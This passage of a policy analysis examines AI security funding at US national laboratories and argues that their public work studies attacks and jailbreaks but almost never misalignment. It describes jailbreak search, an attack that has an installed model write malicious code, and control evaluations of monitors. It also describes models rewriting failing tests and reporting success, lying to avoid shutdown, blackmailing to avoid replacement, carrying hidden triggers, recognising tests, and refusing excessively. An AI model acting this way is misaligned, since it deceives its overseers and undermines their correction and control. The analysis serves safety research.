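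These eight projects are probably funded mostly at the level of Phase I, the small first stage. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) lists Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. Eight would cost $4 million to $6 million, or about 1 to 2 percent of the $293.76 million in funding. This is an estimate because the department gave no total for its selections, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. The largest award, for an Idaho National Laboratory project on designing and running nuclear plants, is worth $60 million over three years.

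Spending on AI security could grow if some of the teams reach Phase II, where awards normally range from $6 million to $15 million over three years. But the department expects only a small fraction of Phase I teams to advance. One Phase II award could easily exceed the cost of all eight Phase I projects, so it's too early to say how much of the call's money will go to security.

### The four laboratories lead none of them

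Oak Ridge, Livermore, Sandia and Pacific Northwest lead none of the eight projects, although they lead 41 in the competition overall. Livermore leads ten Phase I projects, Oak Ridge leads nine (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Department of Energy selects ORNL to lead nine Genesis Mission projects*), Pacific Northwest leads 16 (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, *Genesis Mission Awards to Accelerate AI Integration Across PNNL Science Mission*, 2026) and Sandia leads six (Sandia National Laboratories, *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*). The 41 projects' subjects include fusion, water supply, quantum devices and clouds.

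The rules let each institution lead only one application per focus area, so a laboratory could have led up to three in AI security. It isn't known whether the four applied and lost or chose not to apply. CAISER's specialists may have found the call a poor fit, because it is about protecting scientific research, while much of their work is for defense and homeland security customers.

The laboratories may still take part as partners. Oak Ridge contributes to 32 projects led by others, and Pacific Northwest to 26. A Phase I team must include at least two of three kinds of institution (national laboratories, companies, and universities or nonprofits), so a university working on AI security has a good reason to recruit a laboratory. Brookhaven, for example, is a partner on the Arkansas grid project. The department pays laboratories directly for their share, so the lead institution doesn't control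 all the money.

### Totals that don't measure security spending

Two other large figures are even less informative about security because neither is a budget for protecting models from attack. The 2025 budget law gave the department $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on "transformational" AI models, according to CSIS. Granted AI, a website that advises grant applicants, reports another $115 million for the NNSA to speed up its missions with AI.

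Adding these amounts to the Genesis call could also count some money twice. The call draws on funds from earlier years as well as the current one, and its listed legal authorities include the 2025 law's section on self-improving AI models.

Dollar figures also leave out computing time, which can matter as much as salaries for a tool such as Photon that runs on a supercomputer. Under the Genesis call, the department allocates computing time separately after it chooses the projects, and it expects demand to exceed supply. A team could win a grant and still have to scale back its experiments because it didn't get enough computing time.

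### Do sponsors decide what researchers study?

Different sponsors could ask very different questions about the same kind of model. For example, a utility regulator might have to decide whether electric companies may use an image classifier to find damaged equipment in drone photographs. It would need a test it can apply to every vendor's classifier, with results it can defend in public.

A weapons program wants to use a model to find cracks in a component but has only 50 examples for testing it. Even if the model gets all 50 right, its true error rate could be nearly 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The program therefore needs ways to draw conclusions from very little evidence.

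Perhaps 100,000 travelers pass a border agency's cameras every day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would stop 100 innocent people. An attacker can also walk up to the camera in disguise, so the agency cares about attacks that work in the physical world and don't attract a guard's attention.

The documented projects fit this idea fairly well.

| Work | Sponsor | Evidence of payment | Main question |
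|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern (Oak Ridge) | LDRD | Acknowledgement in the article | Can a person tailor an attack to one image? |
| Cyber range competitions (Oak Ridge) | US Navy | The Navy commissioned them | Which product gives the best protection for its full cost? |
| CAISER at its launch (Oak Ridge) | Unknown | Air Force and Homeland Security named only as partners | How vulnerable is AI in four areas of national security? |
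| AI-FORTS (Sandia) | CESER | Sandia announced the funding | Can AI defend the grid, and can it withstand attack? |
| Mjölnir (Livermore) | Probably CESER | Joint launch | Which energy models best resist attack? |
| PARSE (University of Arizona, with Berkeley Lab) | Office of Science | Selected, subject to negotiation | Can physics help protect scientific AI? |

The Navy competitions are the strongest evidence that a sponsor can affect the research itself, because their scoring counted each product's full cost to the Navy. A university team writing for other computer scientists could easily have measured only accuracy. CESER's projects also match their sponsor's interests, but this is weaker evidence because an energy office would be unlikely to fund anything else.

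The influence of funding is harder to judge for Lantern. It had no outside customer, but its two demonstrations, a vehicle and a face, would suit the Air Force and Homeland Security well. The researchers may have been thinking of future customers. They may also have chosen what they knew best, since one of them, Joel Brogan, leads an Oak Ridge group that works on biometrics and has developed ways to detect deepfakes. Oak Ridge cited its existing strengths to explain CAISER's original four domains.

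Staff expertise also seems to explain some of the work at other laboratories. Bhavya Kailkhura studied decisions based on corrupted data as a doctoral student, before Livermore hired him. At Sandia, Georgios Fragkos had helped develop a neural network to detect attacks on the grid before his team began C2E2, which the CESER-funded GANDALF project will build on. In both cases, money may have gone to people who were already interested in the problem.

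Over a longer period, however, expertise and sponsorship are hard to separate. Edmon Begoli became worried about poisoned models while working on a project for the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department wanted better medical predictions, but it also unintentionally helped produce a specialist in AI security. Sponsors can also choose laboratories that already have the skills they need, and CAISER's search for a managing director suggests that the center actively looks for such customers.

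The Genesis awards show how closely applicants follow a sponsor's wording. One focus area is called "AI for Adversarial Robustness and Resilience," and the Arkansas project's title describes an autonomous framework for "Adversarial Robustness and Resilience." Several other titles repeat the call's phrases about scientific workflows and real-time protection. It is unclear from the titles whether the researchers designed new projects to fit the call or renamed work they already wanted to do.

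The timetable may shape the work more than the wording does. A Phase I team normally faces a decision on its future after six months and has to show on benchmarks that its method works. This favors attacks that produce measurable results quickly, and makes it risky to use those six months finding out whether a problem can be measured at all. Sandia's Trusted AI initiative planned for six years of research, which left more room for failures.

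A better test would follow the same researchers as their funding changes. If a team that studied faces for Homeland Security kept studying them with LDRD money, its expertise would be the more likely explanation for its choice of topic. If it moved to power lines as soon as CESER paid, the more likely explanation would be the sponsor. The test could use only published work, so it would miss research for some of the most demanding sponsors. The Genesis call requires research whose results the teams can publish and forbids applications containing restricted nuclear data, while a weapons program or an intelligence agency may want its findings kept secret.

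## How much of the work concerns misalignment rather than attack?

Very little of the laboratories' public work concerns misalignment. In a sample of 33 papers, talks, tools and projects that Oak Ridge, Livermore, Sandia and Pacific Northwest have made public since 2023, 20 deal mainly with attackers or malicious users and 11 with ordinary errors. None deals mainly with a model that has learned the wrong aims, although one paper with an Oak Ridge co-author touches on the subject.

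### How the count works

The sample covers dated public work that studies how an AI system can fail and has at least one contributor from the four laboratories. It leaves out projects that use AI to protect something else, such as Sandia's C2E2, and announcements too vague to sort. Each item goes under whichever of the four causes of failure from the power grid example it mainly studies.

| Laboratory | Attacker | Malicious user | Ordinary error | Misalignment | Mixed | Total |
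|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Livermore | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Sandia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Pacific Northwest | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| All four | 12 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 33 |

Oak Ridge's four items on attackers are Lantern, the attack on captions, the tests of shrunken models and the report on sharpening programs. Livermore's are the CIFAR-10 study and Mjölnir. Sandia's are the talks by Kegelmeyer and Eugenio, the supply chain survey and the STAISYS project. Pacific Northwest's are the comments on NIST's terminology and the staff's contribution to a report on critical infrastructure.

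Most of the work on malicious users is about jailbreaks. It includes Photon, the SelfGrader filter, STAR-1, *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* and two more Oak Ridge papers: Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues' *Living Off the LLM* (2025) and *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). The other two items are the study of AI-generated images and the biosafety pilot, a joint Sandia and Livermore project that is listed once, under Sandia.

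The items on ordinary error are the most varied. Oak Ridge has FATHOMS-RAG and *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), which tests how far scientists can trust language models. Livermore has TrustLLM, PAGER, Stormbreaker, and the study of compressed language models. Sandia has its maturity model, Acquesta's work on credibility, and the method for checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph. Pacific Northwest has two reports on how people should use generative models: Baweja, Washton and colleagues' *An Ethics-Based Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and Dreslin and Baweja's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025).

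Separate searches for misalignment work covered laboratory websites, preprints and OSTI, the Energy Department's research database. The terms included "deception," "scheming," "reward hacking," "sandbagging" (doing badly on a test on purpose) and "evaluation awareness" (a model recognizing that it is being tested). Searches for Livermore's name with "deception," "scheming," "reward hacking" or "misalignment" found no Livermore papers, and searches for Sandia's name with "misalignment" or "deception" found no Sandia papers. The Pacific Northwest searches also found none, but they used "oversight," "agents" and "robustness" and not "deception," so that result is weaker evidence than the others.

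These shares are rough estimates. Even in a random sample of 33, a count of zero would be compatible with a true share of up to about 9 percent, and this sample isn't random. It draws heavily on units whose stated subject is security, which probably inflates the share for attacks. A paper with one laboratory co-author also counts as much as a whole testbed. The sample excludes classified and unpublished work, and a weapons laboratory that found signs of deception in a model it used might well not publish the finding.

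The answer depends even more on the definition of misalignment than on the sample. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* defines a system as misaligned when its behavior diverges from what its developers or users intended. One example is a model that misses the context and tells someone to walk to a car wash. By that standard, most of the 11 items on ordinary error would count as work on misalignment, and the laboratories would be doing a fair amount of such work. The count uses a narrower definition, limited to wrong aims, because these need different remedies from ordinary errors.

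### The hard cases

The word "alignment" doesn't reliably indicate what a paper is about. *Living Off the LLM*, for example, describes an attacker who has got into a user's account and wants to run malicious code without bringing in any that security software would recognize. The attacker's script looks for a language model already installed on the computer and has it write the missing pieces of the program. In the demonstration, a small Google model called Gemma 3 wrote code that found and deleted files from a training dataset, and set that code to run whenever the computer started.

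A model with good safety training might refuse, so the attacker needs a jailbreak or has to break the job into pieces that look innocent. Oesch and colleagues therefore advise organizations to treat safety alignment as a security feature and "uncensored" models, which people have retrained not to refuse, as a risk. This is good advice, but "alignment" here means a willingness to refuse harmful requests, and the harmful aim comes from the attacker, which is why all the papers on jailbreaks are classified under malicious users.

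Excessive refusal is harder to classify. A chatbot that won't explain how to kill a frozen process may have misread the word "kill". But if its trainers rewarded refusals and seldom penalized unnecessary ones, it may have learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, which is the same kind of fault as the grid model's quiet alarms. TrustLLM measured how often models refused but not why, and most of its other tests look for ordinary errors, so the paper is counted here as work on ordinary errors.

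An agent that exceeds its instructions raises a similar problem, since it may have misunderstood them. Stormbreaker can find where an agent starts to fail, but the number of failures doesn't show why they happened. Stormbreaker is classified here as work on ordinary error. One of the two mixed items is a Georgetown University workshop report on preparing for AI agents, which Samrat Chatterjee of Pacific Northwest co-authored, according to PNNL (2024). The other is Nell Byler's project on image data, which tested natural and adversarial corruption side by side.

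*The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) deals with AI that would defend a computer network by itself. It isn't in the sample, because the AI is the defender and not the thing at risk, but it comes close to the subject of misalignment. Some of the researchers it cites train such defenders by reinforcement learning. A defender rewarded for keeping the number of infected computers low could learn to disconnect every computer, infected or not.

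### The nearest the laboratories come

The searches on deception found only one laboratory-linked paper, the study of automated red teaming, which has a single Oak Ridge co-author. Its researchers built a program that searches for prompts that make a language model misbehave. When some of the prompts emphasized privacy and reduced oversight, the model, which had been refusing, began to discuss how its behavior might differ when it was monitored and when it wasn't.

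The researchers call this a sign of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it expects to be watched. They take it seriously because similar prompts produced it repeatedly, but they don't infer a hidden intention from one transcript. That caution is justified, since a model can generate text about behaving differently without doing so.

Their other case is more convincing. When they told the model how a program would score its answers, it wrote ones that emphasized their compliance with the scoring rules but solved the task less well. This is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, and readers can check for it by examining the model's work.

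The paper still belongs under malicious users, because its method is mostly attacking a model with prompts. Counting it and the other doubtful cases (TrustLLM, Stormbreaker and the report on agents) as misalignment would raise that category's share from zero to 12 percent.

The closest work on human oversight is at Pacific Northwest. Dreslin and Baweja study how analysts interpret a model's uncertainty, to help them rely on the model neither too much nor too little. Baweja and colleagues adapt the review boards that approve experiments on people to review uses of generative AI, and they make the user accountable for monitoring the model's output. They separate safety from misuse and want testing and monitoring to limit the harm if a system deviates from its intended function, as a misaligned model would. However, the risks they discuss in detail are matters such as copyright, leaked personal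 data, bias and users who believe whatever a fluent model writes.

Monitoring of this kind works when the mistakes are visible. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which it failed. People watched a robotic arm through a camera and gave it feedback on how well it grasped objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. More attentive viewers might not have helped, because the arm had learned to produce what they were looking for. None of the laboratory studies of trust in the sample tests a model that has learned to make wrong results look right.

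The laboratories' own statements suggest that this gap reflects their priorities. Soon after CAISER opened, its leaders considered data poisoning and the exploitation of existing vulnerabilities the most pressing risks, Inside Defense reported. ORNL's *AI for national security* divides the risks into misuse of AI and threats to AI systems. Neither category obviously covers a model that goes wrong by itself. At the center's summit, Shaun Gleason, who directs Oak Ridge's Science-Security Initiative, mentioned threats that "emanate from AI systems," according to the laboratory, but he went on to describe a contest with adversaries who want to disrupt, destroy or misuse AI.

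Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses broader language, saying that Kailkhura's team works on methods for "aligning AI models with scientific and national security objectives." The team's publications under that heading are mostly about refusals and reliability.

Adding more laboratories might not change the result much. Argonne National Laboratory's *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications* is about language models that act as scientific assistants, and the danger it describes is adversarial input that manipulates the assistant. Research on misalignment could easily use the same setting.

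Government testers elsewhere do look for misalignment. *Investigating models for misalignment* reports on tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on three of Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The institute notes that a capability test measures what a model can do, whereas an alignment test has to find out whether it will misbehave. The biosafety pilot and most of the TRAINS taskforce's subjects are about capability. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous if someone misuses it, even if the model itself is aligned.

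### Would a jailbreak search find a misaligned model?

The zero in the table would matter less if tools built for attacks also revealed misalignment. CNAS gives this idea some support, saying that many of the same detection and mitigation tools apply to both problems and that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. Photon, which refines published attacks, is a good test case because ORNL has described its method fairly clearly.

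In symbols, a search like this looks for the prompt *x* that gives the highest value of

*J(f(x))*

where *f(x)* is the model's reply and *J* is a judge's score for how badly the reply breaks the rules. Everything the search can find has to show up in the reply, and the judge has to recognize it.

Such a search could find some misaligned behavior. *Eliciting and Analyzing Emergent Misalignment in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models* (2025) describes conversations that drew deception out of models without an explicit jailbreak. In one scenario, an Anthropic model playing an archive's guardian reasons that a truthful answer will get it shut down and that a lie will let it continue its mission. A program could generate thousands of variations on that story and keep the ones that produce the most lies. The lies would be hard to interpret, though, because a model in a melodramatic story may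 only be playing its part.

The search would miss misbehavior that looks like good work. For example, suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test. The agent can't find the fault, so it rewrites the test and reports that everything passes. The request is harmless, and the reply is polite and contains nothing forbidden, so *J* is zero. To catch the agent, the tester needs to compare its report with the actual files.

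*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in AI agents, treats behavior as deceptive only if what an agent says or does differs from the information it has or from the real state of its environment. Its tasks include reporting tool results, writing code under test and working through long interactions.

Even for jailbreaks, the text of a reply can be misleading once a model has tools. *LITMUS* (2026) ran 819 dangerous test cases on six leading agents in real operating systems and found that what an agent wrote often didn't match what happened on the computer. A search that scored only the text would therefore get some results wrong.

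The table below applies this to five invented cases.

| Behavior | Would a jailbreak search find it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Gives forbidden instructions when asked for a scene in a novel | Yes, if the judge is good | Human specialists to check the instructions |
| Sabotages code when it sees a secret phrase | Only if the search happens on the phrase | Records of how developers trained the model |
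| Rewrites a failed test and reports success | No | Comparing the report with the files |
| Keeps alarms quiet while a power line overheats | No | Measuring the temperature of the line |
| Behaves well because it recognizes a test | No | Tests that closely resemble real work |

The second case resembles experiments, described by CNAS, in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to behave harmfully when a trigger was present. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training, including adversarial training.

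The last case is probably the most serious for a tool like Photon. In some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be taking a test, while its predecessor did so less than 10 percent of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. A stream of strange prompts from a published catalog of attacks looks nothing like ordinary use, so a model that can recognize tests at all should recognize that one.

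Photon's search method could still be useful, because it needs only a list of settings and a score for each trial. Instead of describing attacks, the settings could describe features of ordinary tasks, such as how hard the job is, how the instructions mention a deadline and whether anyone appears to be checking. The score could be the gap between the agent's report and the truth. But Oak Ridge would first have to build thousands of simulated workplaces in which software can always check the agent's report against the truth, which would be much more work than changing the search.

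### The argument for doing more

CNAS makes the strongest argument that misalignment is a national security problem in its own right. Its recommendations are for CAISI, research funders such as DARPA, and the agencies that buy and use AI. They don't single out the national laboratories, so the claim that these laboratories neglect misalignment is based on counts like the one above, not on CNAS's findings.

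Like the grid model, a misaligned weapon could do more harm as it becomes more capable. CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things and gets better at finding them. A misaligned system may also consistently pursue the wrong objective and resist correction, whereas a merely unreliable one makes scattered mistakes that operators can fix.

Testing may not reveal misalignment. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. The agent did this perfectly. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, and nothing in training had distinguished that from reaching the coin.

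War could expose such faults more often than civilian life does, because it produces situations the models weren't trained for, including some that an enemy creates on purpose. Companies mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an intelligence agency may need a model that hides information from people without clearances or deceives an adversary. The agency must then also make sure that the model won't do the same to its own operators.

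Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behavior, proposed a related plan in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025). Under the plan, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, NIST and CAISI would strengthen their tests of whether models are reliable and governable.

The laboratories would have some advantages here. Besides the cleared staff and classified computers that make them useful to CAISI, they have realistic simulations of power grids and networks. CNAS wants evaluation environments that replicate national security systems, which it compares to cyber ranges, and Oak Ridge has run a cyber range for years. The laboratories also don't sell AI models, so they have less reason than a developer to want a good result, although their growing partnerships with developers weaken this argument.

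### The argument for staying with attacks

The opposing view is that attacks are a proven danger, while the evidence on misalignment comes mostly from artificial experiments. In a comment to the government, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, warned that as federal agencies adopt agents, adversaries can reuse attacks that already work on conventional AI. It regards the combination of a model and its tools as especially hard to secure (FDD 2026). An agency about to give an agent access to its files needs help defending against such attacks now.

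Some of the evidence for attacks is indirect. Oesch and colleagues cite the Russian group Sandworm, which cut power in Ukraine in 2022 using tools already on a substation's system. No AI was involved, but the case shows that attackers will use whatever is installed, which may come to include language models.

The experiments on misalignment have obvious weaknesses too. In one test, Anthropic gave leading models access to emails about an executive's affair, and the models blackmailed him to avoid being replaced. CNAS accepts that the scenario was contrived and that models had so far behaved worse in experiments than in use. It also cites less dramatic evidence from conversations that resembled real use, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes invented citations or claimed to have done things it hadn't, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user.

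In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, which made it harder to call the danger hypothetical. Those incidents don't by themselves prove misalignment, since an agent might break into a system because it misunderstood the limits of its task. But they caused damage without an outside attacker, and research on jailbreaks alone would not have prevented it.

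A second argument for leaving misalignment research to the companies is that they are better at it. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a call for research proposals from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, says that the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. They have the models, the computers and, most importantly, the training records. In its work with OpenAI, Apollo Research trained models not to secretly break rules, then ran 26 evaluations to see whether the improvement carried over to other failures, such as sabotage, reward hacking and sandbagging. A national laboratory would have needed the company's help to do that training on a commercial model.

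It could have done much of the second half. The British institute tested an unreleased model because Anthropic gave it access, and CAISI has agreements that could give the national laboratories similar access. Schmidt Sciences points out that companies have weaker incentives to do basic safety research than to improve their products, especially when the research's benefits are distant or go to everyone. So although the companies' lead is a good reason for the laboratories not to repeat the companies' work, it doesn't justify avoiding research on misalignment.

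Control evaluations, as CNAS calls them, are probably the most natural starting point for the laboratories because they require red teams more than access to training. The testers assume that a model is working against its operators and check whether the safeguards would stop it. The red team gets the same tools the model would have, such as an email account and access to a code repository, and tries to do harm without being noticed.

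At Oak Ridge, for instance, a red team on the cyber range could play an agent that maintains a laboratory's software. Suppose the team tried 50 times to slip a harmful change into the code, and the monitoring system caught 41 of the attempts. The researchers would study the nine it missed. People may not think of everything a model would try, and a model can work faster and for longer, so 41 out of 50 would be an optimistic figure. The exercise would also improve defenses against ordinary attacks, since an intruder who hijacked the agent would have the same email account and access to the code.
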